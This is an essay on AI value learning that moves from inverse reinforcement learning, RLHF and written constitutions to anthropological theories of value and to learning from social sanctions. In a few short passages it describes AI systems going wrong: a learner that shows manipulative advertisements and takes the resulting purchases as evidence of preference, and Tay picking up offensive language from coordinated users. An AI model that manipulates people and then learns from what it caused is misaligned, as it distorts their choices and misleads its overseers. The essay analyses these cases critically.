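Many rewards fit the same behavior, so according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell looked for one that made the observed policy optimal and also had other useful properties, such as separating that policy clearly from worse ones. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied the idea to tasks like driving. A good driver balances speed against safety and comfort but would struggle to write down how much each counts. Abbeel and Ng assumed the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features and used demonstrations to learn how to do the task.

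In all this work, the reward belongs to a single demonstrator. Other people can affect that reward only as part of her surroundings, like other cars on the road.

### Choosing the better answer

People don't always do what is best for them, so later researchers allowed for mistakes. The usual formula, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise, makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β U(c)). U(c) is the utility the person can expect from c, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to choosing the best option every time. For two options with scores r(A) and r(B), the formula becomes:

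P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

AI companies have used this formula to train chatbots, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A labeller, usually a paid contractor, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that the formula makes the labellers' actual choices as likely as possible. With β set to 1, an answer has a 50 percent chance of being picked if the two scores are equal, 73 percent if it leads by one point, and 88 percent if it leads by two. The engineers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

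The economists' utility numbers of the 1930s recorded only an order, but here the gaps between scores matter too, and their size depends on how often labellers disagree. A gap of one point might mean that 73 labellers in 100 firmly prefer answer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or that all 100 are unsure and lean towards A. Engineers can't tell these cases apart once they pool the choices.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, add that the comparisons usually come from a small group of contractors, who follow instructions from an even smaller group of company employees. Tracing how any one comparison affected what the chatbot later wrote is also very hard. Value here is a number attached to one answer in one conversation, based on the pooled choices of labellers who may never have needed the advice themselves.

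### Telling wants from mistakes

Both methods need an assumption about how people make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that without such an assumption, an observer cannot learn both a person's wants and their mistakes just by watching.

Their example is a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat Alice's hand, but Bob has been playing as if he holds that pair. She can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and lose the hand. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and believes from his confident manner that he will. Either of these opposite wants would lead her to call.

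In their notation, a planner p is whatever turns a person's reward R into her behaviour π, so p(R) = π. The planner includes all her good sense and all her biases. The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Even if he knew what Alice would do in every possible situation, there would always be several answers. For her choice between calling and folding, three of them are:

| What Alice wants | Reward for calling | Reward for folding | How she chooses |
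|---|---|---|---|
| To call | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Not to call | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Calls whatever the rewards are |

All three predict that she calls. More generally, any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because one can always suppose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour anyway.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not rule out the second and third rows, silly as they seem. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe the planner and the reward. By that measure, a person who wants something and pursues it is hardly simpler than one who wants the opposite and always gets it wrong, because two minus signs turn one description into the other. The silly explanations are also among the shortest,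 since they add almost nothing to a bare description of the behaviour.

A sensible account of a human being is probably longer. It has to include, for instance, how much an irrelevant number raises the price a person offers for a box of chocolates, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argued for this but did not prove it. They pointed out that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and that the same person may change her mind when somebody argues with her.

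They argued that we can still judge what other people want, as we do every day, often agreeing, because we share assumptions about what people are likely to want and which mistakes they are likely to make. They called these normative assumptions, noted that they do not come from observation alone, and proposed that researchers look for the smallest set that would be enough. One possibility was to look at how Alice reaches her decision. If the calculation in her head uses the cards, she is after the money, and if it uses Bob's manner, she is after Bob. But the observer would first have to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob.

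The formula for comparisons contains a normative assumption of this kind. If an engineer reverses the sign of every score and of β, the formula gives the same probabilities, so the data fit a labeller who usually picks the better answer and one who usually picks the worse equally well. Engineers rule out the second labeller by never letting β fall below zero, which is reasonable. But the formula also treats all other mistakes as random, and some are not. If labellers tend to trust a confident tone, the reward model will give confident answers higher scores, as if people valued confidence itself.

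The result also applies to asking people what they want, because what a person says is behaviour too, and an observer has to assume that she usually means it.

Later work has mostly searched for better assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that in 2019 Shah and others suggested learning people's biases along with their preferences, but object that this requires some limit on what the biases could be. They propose assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Someone who buys the same bread every week may be avoiding the trouble of comparing loaves, so it would be wrong to infer that she dislikes the others. They think this assumption may avoid the problem that simplicity could not solve. But it is also normative, so the 2017 result still holds. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and thought it extremely difficult to carry out.

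Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also show that the problem gets worse when a utility function can cover a person's whole history rather than a single moment. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples more. But her behaviour also fits a utility function that gives 1 to buying exactly ten apples and then two oranges, and 0 to everything else. That function would be useless for predicting what she will buy next week.

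A value learner that can influence people may also help produce the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann gave the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products, and concludes that they like the products. They proposed that a system overrides what people want whenever it steers them into situations where their own habits serve them badly. But we can apply this test only if we already know what people want.

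### Writing the values down

A company can write values down instead of inferring them. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, published a method for this, Constitutional AI, in 2022. People write a short list of principles, and a language model, rather than a human labeller, uses them to compare possible answers. Engineers then train the chatbot on the model's choices.

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic ran a trial on Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's statements, to find out what the public would put on such a list. Statements with broad support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Klingefjord and colleagues doubt that everybody who voted for these had the same value in mind. Vague statements probably do well in such votes because people can agree with them for different reasons.

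Companies still write documents of this kind. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) groups Constitutional AI with the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, and calls the approach "values-as-text". Its main objection is that such a text doesn't settle how its own words apply. If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, being helpful might mean supplying them, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers. A company that later adds "but be safe" can't easily predict how the new words will interact with the old ones.

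People often manage with vague instructions, and a good teaching assistant would know what to do about the exam. A capable language model may know too, because it has learned from a great deal of human writing how people use words like "helpful". Klingefjord and colleagues accept that relying on this "could work!" but object that nobody could then inspect the model's values or check that they were any better than average. This objection applies however capable the model is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubted that language models could reason well about moral questions, but they relied on studies published between 2022 and 2024, which are weak evidence about newer models.

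Written principles now express the values of a company, or of the people who voted on them, rather than those of one demonstrator or a pool of labellers. The model has to apply them anew in each conversation.

### Reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether a value learner should look for preferences at all. The usual approach, which they call "preferentist", assumes that people roughly act to satisfy their preferences, that any rational agent maximizes expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy its user's preferences or, if it serves many people, their combined preferences.

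Their first objection is about what a reward can express. If the reward for a whole life is the sum of the rewards at each moment, U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …, then each term depends only on the current state and action. Paying a friend £20 today is a different act if you promised to last week, but a reward of this form can't reflect the difference unless the designer includes the promise in the description of today's state.

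Scoring options with a single number also implies that any two can be compared. Suppose someone has to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country where she would be comfortable but have no political freedom. She may not prefer either, and may not find them equally good. If they were equally good to her, adding a small payment to one would make her prefer it. A system that had to score each option would still rank them, and might then steer her towards the one it ranked higher.

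The more basic objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest thinking of a decision in three steps:

1. **Evaluate.** The person judges the options by several standards, such as honesty, beauty or health.
2. **Commensurate.** She weighs these judgments against one another as far as she can in that situation.
3. **Decide.** She acts on the result, which may leave some options unranked.

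A value learner that records only the third step, the choice, cannot predict what a person would do when the options change. If it records that someone chose one film over another, but not that she chose it for the acting, it has little basis for predicting whether she would choose a third.

An economist might say that a utility function can include these standards as weighted features. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much to recommend this, and they accept simple rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade everything off. But they reply that some standards are too complicated to treat as a visible feature of an option. For example, to judge whether an act was helpful, you have to work out what the other person was trying to do. They say their paper is a broad review with brief arguments and did not aim to prove any one point decisively.

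"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate them. This moves value further from the individual than the other approaches do, because a standard for assistants does not belong to any one user. But the paper's three-step account of how people decide still describes a process inside one person.

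### Interviews with five hundred Americans

If preferences come from reasons, a value learner could ask people for those reasons. Klingefjord and colleagues defined values as "not merely instrumental" criteria that people use in making choices. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend will want one that is open and quiet enough to talk in. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects what she cares about.

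They recruited 500 people who matched the American population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions a user might put to a chatbot: a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, a parent's question about how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or a question about the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot running on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then interviewed each participant about how an assistant should answer. When people replied with a slogan, it asked about their own choices and what they had paid attention to. It summarised the result on a "values card", which the participant could correct. Ninety-seven percent ended up with a card, including some who had begun with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

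In the second stage, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from living by one card to living by another. Participants read three each and said whether the person in the story had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, producing a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, which gives a value more credit for an arrow from a highly ranked value than for one from a low-ranked value.

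The median participant took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1 percent felt that the process had represented them well, and 89 percent thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. About 70 percent said they had learned something about other people's values. In 60 interviews, the participant said she had had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, labeled "Informed Autonomy" on its card, rose in the PageRank order as more people took part but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers took this as a sign that their method can bring out relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance.

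Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change seem like a gain in wisdom, so readers may have agreed partly because the story was well told, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. A stronger test would give other readers an equally persuasive story of the opposite change. The researchers also report that participants were as likely to choose a card from a different question as one from their own (38.3 against 38.2 percent), and infer that the values apply beyond the case that produced them. But the cards had already been sorted for similarity to the participant's own value, and people who did not look closely at them would have produced the same result. All the participants were American, and the researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph.

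Each values card comes from one person's own choices, but an arrow depends on what many people think of a change in somebody else. This makes the graph partly collective, unlike the labellers' scores. However, each participant judged a fictional person alone, without speaking to the others.

### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment*, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman later wrote with Zhi-Xuan and about thirty others, argues that aligning a chatbot with its user achieves little if the institutions around it distort what the user wants. For example, someone may join a social network to feel close to friends. The recommendation system records this as engagement, the company reports it as daily users, and investors see it as quarterly revenue. None of these figures measures whether the person felt any closer to their friends.

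Edelman and colleagues call for "thick models of value", which would record why something matters as well as how it ranks. A record of preferences alone looks the same whether a man puts his career before his family out of ambition or because others expect it of him. Someone who claps after a concert is showing appreciation, because that is what clapping means there, and a model that treats it as a private taste for clapping misrepresents it. Edelman and colleagues suggest several ways for a model to determine what counts as a value. It could accept only what people think is part of living well, require a link to what a community does in practice, test whether the value would still make sense from other people's points of view, or test whether it improves on an earlier one.

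Edelman and colleagues insist that such a model need not favour any way of life, just as a grammar does not determine what people say. The comparison is only partly convincing. They treat "Family Values" and "Abolish the Police" as slogans that may hide a value, and ask the speaker for something more personal. But a person may sincerely believe that justice requires abolishing the police, and that turning this into a fact about her own choices misses the point. Any model that separates values from slogans has to take a side on such cases. Edelman and colleagues accept that their approach takes a stance on what values are, and argue that preference models do too, through the choice of which comparisons to ask about.

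They say the programme is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The most developed example is the moral graph, which starts from interviews with individuals. Their theory treats value as something people share through norms and roles, but they have so far collected evidence from one person at a time.

### A week of conversations with Claude

People also reveal values when they use a chatbot for ordinary purposes. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude between 18 and 25 February 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer required judgment and not just facts. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rather than researchers read these conversations and listed the values in each as short labels, such as "patient autonomy".

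In each conversation, the researchers counted the values that Claude stated and those that its choices implied, citing Samuelson's revealed preference theory. For users, they counted only values stated outright. For example, if a user couldn't choose between a resort and a campground for a family reunion and said he wanted it to strengthen family bonds, they would apply the label "family bonds" but not "economic inclusivity", even if he had mentioned the cost.

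The search found 3,307 distinct values for Claude and 2,483 for users. Claude expressed about four per conversation, most often helpfulness (23.4 percent of conversations), professionalism (22.9) and transparency (17.4). Users' values were more scattered. The most common was authenticity, at 3.8 percent, and conversations with this label were most often about marketing copy, fiction and career materials. A user who asks for authentic marketing copy may be describing the text she needs and may not care about authenticity in her own life.

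Some of Claude's values depended heavily on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" appeared unusually often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude supported the user's values in 42.7 percent of the conversations. In 6.6 percent it offered another way to look at them, and in 5.4 percent it resisted, usually when users wanted something harmful or against the rules. It was more likely to state its own values openly when it resisted or redirected the user.

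One step of the analysis found no stated human values in 54.9 percent of conversations, while another found human values in 64.3 percent. The second step may have counted less explicit values, but Huang and colleagues do not reconcile the two figures. Human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with the labels 98.8 percent of the time. The researchers acknowledge, though, that a Claude model may be quick to find helpfulness when judging another Claude model. The study's list also excludes any value that appeared in only one or a few conversations.

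The study was mainly meant to show how Claude behaves, and it does that well. As a record of what people value, it is limited because it looks at single conversations, without following users from one to the next or finding out what happened afterwards. It labels the man planning the reunion based on what he typed, but whether the reunion strengthened the family would depend on relatives who took no part in the conversation.

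## What a value learner would need to observe if value lies in social action

To learn whether the reunion did the family any good, an observer would have to find out who came, who cooked, who wasn't invited, and whether the cousins were still calling one another a year later. Munn, Turner and Graeber would have looked for its value there rather than in what the man typed to a chatbot. None of them wrote about value learners, so the list below is an inference from their theories. The two examples after it are invented.

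### Seven kinds of evidence

If the three were right, a value learner would need to observe at least these things:

1. The act and the effort behind it. If people ultimately value actions, the record has to start with who did what, and at what cost. Two dinners can look the same on the table although one host cooked all day and the other ordered in, and guests who know this will thank them differently.

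2. The token that carries the act's value, and whether people count it, rank it or treat it as unique. A learner that gives everything a number will make comparisons that nobody in the society can make. Suppose it scores Kayapo chanting 3, oratory 2 and keening 1. One chant and one keening then equal two speeches. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 keep the same order, but now the chant and the keening win by 101 to 4. The Kayapo ranking supports neither sum. Some work has hardly any token at all. Graeber remarked that people in his own society picture the reward for unpaid work at home mostly as love, or as being able to play with their grandchildren one day.

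3. The audience whose recognition counts. The same act may count for a great deal before one audience and for nothing before another. The learner also needs to know whose opinion never crosses a person's mind. One of Graeber's examples was anthropologists and the janitors who clean their buildings, and he added that it works in the other direction too.

4. Effects that return later and far away. A Gawan host may wait years for a shell, so a record of one evening, or one conversation, stops too early. Discounting can make this worse. If a designer sets the discount factor at 0.9 a year, a shell that arrives after ten years counts for about a third as much as one that arrives today.

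5. Work done out of public view. An audience sees only the end of the work. For the analyst, Graeber wrote, society is all the actions that made it possible for someone to impress an audience, and many of these are small. Kayapo women spend a great deal of time painting their children's bodies and one another's, and Turner thought that they express an idea of what a person is each time they do it.

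6. What people condemn. Gawans explain good conduct partly by describing the witch, who does the reverse. According to Graeber, the anthropologist Maurice Bloch noted that rituals often present a value through a vivid display of its opposite, such as decay or disorder. In the part of Madagascar where Graeber worked, people felt themselves to be a community largely through their efforts to suppress witchcraft. A record of choices between acceptable options would contain none of this.

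7. Disputes over what should count. If politics is a contest over what is important, the majority's answer may only be the result of the latest round. A learner that recorded the American referendums on gay marriage in 2004 would have got the votes right and missed an argument that went the other way within about a decade.

AI researchers already collect some of this evidence. Demonstrations record acts, interviews record people's reasons, and paid labellers serve as a kind of audience, though nobody was trying to win their good opinion. But none of these methods collects evidence from people who heard about an act later.

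### Ten baskets on the coast and ten in the hills

In an invented example, two gardeners each harvest ten baskets of yams, keep two and give away eight. The gardener on the coast feeds guests from other islands, who go home and talk about him. The gardener in the hills hands his eight baskets to an official who has threatened to burn the garden of anyone who brings fewer.

Suppose a learner records only the baskets. It assumes that each man cares about the food he keeps, k, and the food he gives away, g, and that his utility is

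u = ln k + w ln g.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each extra basket matter less than the one before, and w is the weight he puts on giving. With ten baskets to divide, he does best when g equals w times k. Both men give eight and keep two, so w is 4 for both, and the learner infers that they are equally generous.

The next year the official leaves and nobody replaces him. The learner predicts that the hill gardener will give away eight baskets again, but he keeps all ten. On the coast, a trader the gardener has never met lands and asks for him by name.

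Under Munn's definition, the two men's choices differ in value even though they match. The coastal gifts have created relations that last beyond the meal and reach people who were not there. The official owes the hill gardener nothing and may not remember him, and the gardener probably avoids any road where he might meet the official.

Graeber suggested that people can take a surplus from others in two ways. They can take it directly as goods, with force in the background, as the official does, or indirectly as value, which is much harder to see.

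### A hundred hours before the ceremony

The next invented case is about taking value indirectly. A household spends 100 hours bringing up a child and growing food for the child's naming ceremony. The mother works 70 of these hours and the father 30. The ceremony lasts five hours, and the father leads it while the village watches. Everyone agrees afterwards that he did it beautifully.

A learner with evidence only of what people recognise in public has data on 5 of the 105 hours. In those five hours the father does everything and the mother nothing, though she does two thirds of the work over the full 105. If someone asks the learner who in the village deserves respect, or whose advice on children to follow, it will name the father. This repeats the appropriation that Turner described among the Kayapo.

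More cameras would not be enough to correct this, because hours don't measure importance. A learner that gave the mother two thirds of the credit because she did two thirds of the hours would be using another crude rule. The ceremony also contributes to the value, as a chief's chant does, so its share is neither 5 percent nor 100 percent.

A value learner that judged the importance of work by how much other work depends on it would take the existing division of work as given, even if it measured dependence correctly. Turner discusses a finding by Claire Lorrain, who studied the Kulina of south-western Amazonia. Kulina men can do their tasks without women's help, whereas each of the women's tasks needs a man to have done something first. The men's work would therefore count as more important. Turner accepted Lorrain's finding and thought it held across the region, but he said it left open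 the main question, which was how women came to have the dependent tasks.

The hidden 100 hours can show the learner where its evidence is missing. It would then have to ask the mother what she was trying to do and the neighbours what they knew about it.

### Putting reputation and threat into the formula

An economist has a strong reply to the case of the two gardeners. The learner made a mistake because its formula left things out, and the remedy is to put them in. On the coast, 4 ln g can stay, but it now stands for the renown that guests bring. In a year without guests it drops out. In the hills, the gardener's utility is

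u = ln k − F if he gives fewer than eight baskets, and u = ln k if he gives eight or more,

where F is how bad the punishment would be for him. Keeping ten baskets instead of two is worth ln 10 − ln 2, or about 1.61, so he gives up exactly eight whenever F is larger than that. When the official leaves, F becomes zero and he keeps everything. The formulas now predict what both men do, and they fix each man's goal in advance, so Graeber's charge of circularity does not apply.

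This reply works, but it depends on information that was not in the baskets. Somebody had to find out that the coastal guests talk when they get home, that the hill gardener faces an official rather than a friend, and what the official does to people who refuse. Most of this information is on the list above.

The theory of action supports two claims that are easily confused. The first is that a learner needs evidence about other people's conduct and reactions as well as the chooser's own behaviour. The economist's reply relies on this claim. The second is that value is not in people's heads. The reply disputes this by treating renown as a term in the coastal gardener's own utility. On this view, he wants to be known, and his guests matter as the means of satisfying that want.

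Suppose the guests forget the coastal gardener as soon as they get home, and he never finds out. He goes on feeding visitors and is content. The economist can still deny that he got what he wanted, because he wanted to be famous, not just to feel famous. So both sides agree that his success depends on people he can't see. They differ only over whether "value" refers to his wish or to what happens among the guests. I think a learner could manage here without settling that question.

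The mother's 70 hours are a harder case. Suppose that everyone in the village, including her, ranks leading a ceremony far above bringing up a child. A learner of preferences would correctly report that ranking, but Turner would say that it had missed most of the value, which the mother produced and nobody recognised. So in this case it matters whether value is in people's heads. Turner seems right about who did the work, but without an agreed test of importance, we cannot use his theory to prove that the villagers are wrong about its value.

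### Teaching machines with approval and disapproval

A few AI researchers have already built or proposed systems that learn from how a group treats its members. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) simulated a group of artificial agents that learned separately but could all see every punishment. Each agent had a component that classified observed behaviour as approved or disapproved, and a built-in motive to punish what the group punished. Norms emerged among the agents. Such a group could presumably settle on a useless rule as firmly as on a useful one, so the researchers also looked at when the norms benefited the group.

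The agents did not need to know one another's rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that punishments may be the only public signal when agents cannot share such information. But the designers built in the agents' wish to agree with the group, so the simulation can show what happens once agents care what others approve of, but not why anyone would start to care.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) makes a much broader argument about how people know what is appropriate in a given place and how machines might learn it. It defines a sanction as anything said or done that conveys social approval or disapproval, whether or not it reaches the person it concerns. If you tell your friends that you were appalled by something the president did, the president will never know, but your friends may change their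 idea of how a president should behave. Fame on Gawa also spreads through talk that the person concerned need not hear.

Their model of a person contains no reward. It has a memory m of past events, including what other people did. When the person observes a situation o, it calls up what is relevant, written z(o, m), and a network p, which works like a language model, completes the pattern with an action a. The person is sensitive to a sanction if

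p(a | z(o, m′)) < p(a | z(o, m)),

where m′ is the same memory, except that somebody's disapproval now follows the action. Suppose you remember a man who put his feet on the table at a party. If you also remember his sister complaining about it in the kitchen, you are less likely to put your own feet up, although nobody has ever scolded you for it.

On this theory, a behaviour is a norm when a widespread pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternative, and people keep sanctioning that way because others always have. A norm also has to hold among strangers. One of the researchers grew up in a family that made everyone wash their hands on coming home, which they count as a family convention rather than a norm.

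In this model, Leibo and colleagues place norms inside individual heads, in memories and in the brain's connections, and they suggest which parts of the brain might hold them. But nobody could learn the norms by studying only one person's choices, because their content comes from what many people approve of. Someone can therefore reject the idea that value lies outside the head and still accept that a learner needs social evidence.

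Sanctions can also reveal distinctions that don't show up in results. Leibo and colleagues describe a study by Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd among the Turkana, herders in north-west Kenya who raid other groups for cattle. Mathew and Boyd told people stories about a warrior who had failed to contribute to the fighting, and asked whether they would criticise him, refuse to lend him an animal or forbid him to marry their daughter. People were much more willing to do these things if he had been a coward than if he had lacked skill, a distinction an observer could not have made by counting captured cattle.

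But a learner first has to recognise sanctions, and this depends on local custom. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, living with an Inuit family in northern Canada, missed repeated warnings not to show her emotions in public, and her hosts had to use stronger and stronger ones before she understood. For online communities, Leibo and colleagues suggest that systems should detect disapproval in what people write as well as in clicks on a "dislike" button, which some groups never use. They would also use records of moderators' past decisions, such as removing posts and banning users. This is a sensible place to start, though Gawan witchcraft would still be difficult. When a speaker begs unknown witches to stop, the disapproval is plain, but nobody has seen the act it refers to.

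### Enforced but not valued

The hill village shows the risk of inferring values directly from sanctions. Suppose the official punishes the whole village when one household falls short. People start scolding neighbours who hold back yams, and their children grow up doing the same. Giving eight baskets is now a norm by the definition above, and a learner would observe disapproval of anyone who gives less, even if no villager thinks the official ought to have the yams.

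Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an idea of what is appropriate can keep people from talking about politics, and so from discovering how many of them dislike the regime. They also point out that many people once considered the practices of slavery appropriate, and they do not claim that a norm is good because people enforce it. They think a society can hold together despite deep disagreement about values, as long as it has ways of settling conflicts. They are not mainly trying to find out what people value, and they think researchers should ask "how can we live together?" rather than what the meaning of life is. Graeber, by contrast, thought that politics was always about the meaning of life. A system built on Leibo and colleagues' theory might learn to behave appropriately almost anywhere and still learn little about what the people there live for.

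Conversely, nobody enforces much of what people value. Kayapo men admire the chief's chanting, but they do not punish a man who never becomes a chief. The definition of a norm covers both praise and blame, but it treats them as interchangeable, because a convention that praises one option and one that blames the other both make the choice a norm. In ordinary life they work differently. We blame people for driving on the wrong side of the road but don't praise them for driving on the correct side. We praise a host who gives a feast but don't blame one who serves soup. A learner that recorded praise and blame separately could begin to distinguish what people require of everyone from what they admire in a few.

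Three other signs also follow from the gardeners' case, not from any experiment. An observer can check whether people keep doing something after enforcement stops, whether they complain about the rule among friends, and whether those who obey it want their children to do the same. All three would reveal what the hill gardener thinks of the rule.

### What the learner should not see

The difficulty is that many of these signs come from private life. Complaints among friends are useful evidence because the friends expect them to stay private, and the mother does most of her 70 hours at home. A learner that followed the theory faithfully would have to watch families and listen to gossip, so a company or government that used one would be operating a surveillance system.

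Leibo and colleagues argue for giving machines more context. A chatbot usually has no information about who is speaking to it, why, or how many people are listening, and this causes mistakes. Leibo and colleagues cite studies in which automated systems flagged posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts, and gave high toxicity scores to drag queens' affectionate insults to one another. More information about the speakers would help, but it also lets a system learn to discriminate and can identify people who would rather stay anonymous.

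The researchers recommend the standard of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argued that privacy depends on information flowing in ways that suit the setting it came from. A woman who tells her sister which parent gets up for the baby has not agreed to tell a software company. Collecting such information would be worse in the hills, because a list of villagers who give only out of fear is good evidence of what they value, but the official would want it too.

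One way round this is to have many small systems instead of a single one. Leibo and colleagues imagine communities and app makers each adapting a copy of a general model to their own standards. Someone who opens a comedy-writing app has already shown what kind of talk she expects, so the app doesn't need to know anything else about her. People who dislike a community's standards can move to another. Leibo and colleagues admit that this works badly when leaving is hard, as it is when all your friends are members. Among the Kayapo, chiefs refused to let young couples leave a house or a village, and the people with most reason to object to a standard may often be those who can't leave.

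Small systems would also miss what happens between communities. On Gawa, one system for gardeners and another for sailors would each record only half of the path from giving a meal to receiving a shell.

### Whose reactions should teach it

In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it learned from the people who talked to it. A group of users organised to teach it offensive language, which it quickly learned. Leibo and colleagues say that a system should check whether a user is a trustworthy guide to a community's norms before learning from them, and that engineers should test a newly learned norm before the system acts on it.

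This would help against a prank like the one played on Tay. But anyone who opposes a norm is a poor guide to it almost by definition. If the mother in the ceremony began telling her neighbours that they praised the wrong parent, her disapproval would not match the village's usual pattern, and the filter might well discard it. Graeber thought politics was about disputes like hers. A better system would keep her objection as evidence of a dispute, and record who made it and who agreed. It would still need some way to tell her from the pranksters who trained Tay. I doubt the pattern of sanctions alone would be enough, because she and they would differ in their reasons and in what they had at stake.

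The loudest reactions are unrepresentative too. People on social media often share an angry post to show which group they belong to, and sharing takes one click. Leibo and colleagues note that the resulting pile-on can look unanimous to those who take part. In a small community the problem may be too few reactions. Everyone benefits from a well-taught shared chatbot, so each member is tempted to leave the correcting to others, and the chatbot may end up with the standards of the few who corrected it.

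Even a perfectly representative sample of reactions would carry over existing inequality. Linda Babcock and other economists found in 2017 that women volunteer more often than men for necessary but unrewarding tasks, are asked more often, and say yes more often. A system that correctly inferred norms from these requests and thanks would treat asking a woman to take the minutes as normal. If it then assigned the tasks in an office, women would go on doing them, and their colleagues' thanks would seem to confirm that it had learned correctly.

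### When the learner joins the audience

A value learner deployed as a chatbot also influences the people it observes. Leibo and colleagues point out that chatbots already sanction people by refusing requests, objecting to users' assumptions and passing judgment on people users describe. They argue that if enough people read these judgments, the judgments will affect what a whole culture thinks a parent or a politician ought to do. In Graeber's terms, a chatbot joins a person's audience as soon as she cares how it judges her.

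It is uncertain how many people do care about a chatbot's opinion. Leibo and colleagues note that a user can't learn what her friends believe from a chatbot's opinion, and that she may dismiss it as the voice of a company. They worry more about companion chatbots, which adapt to a single user. Someone who tries out a racist joke on a companion and gets no objection may conclude that such jokes are acceptable, and if it jokes back, that they are normal. They suggest that a companion should represent the standards of the wider society as well as its user's, and be willing to reproach its user mildly. But they also worry that a government could order every chatbot to correct impolite speech.

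A value learner has the problem that its reports can change the evidence it learns from. Suppose that 55 people in a village of 100 approve of feeding strangers and 45 do not. The learner reports, accurately, that the village approves. Ten of the 45 read this and decide to go along with their neighbours. The next survey finds 65 in favour, and the learner becomes more confident, although its own report caused the increase. Something similar may happen with text. Leibo and colleagues expect that machines will have helped to write most of what is on the internet, so later models will learn moral common sense partly from earlier ones. They warn that the norms could drift away from human values if people have no way of sanctioning the machines.

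To account for its own influence, a learner would need records of what people approved of before it gave an opinion, and some places where it gives none. Researchers could then compare what people approve of with and without its influence, as in a trial. Such places will become scarcer as people use these systems for more things, and a village that has never consulted one may differ from its neighbours in other ways.

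The coastal gardener would also be affected if traders began to consult a system that lists generous hosts. He would have good reason to feed guests who report their meals to it before those who don't, and his name would travel further. The system would not list a neighbour who fed a sick stranger and told nobody.
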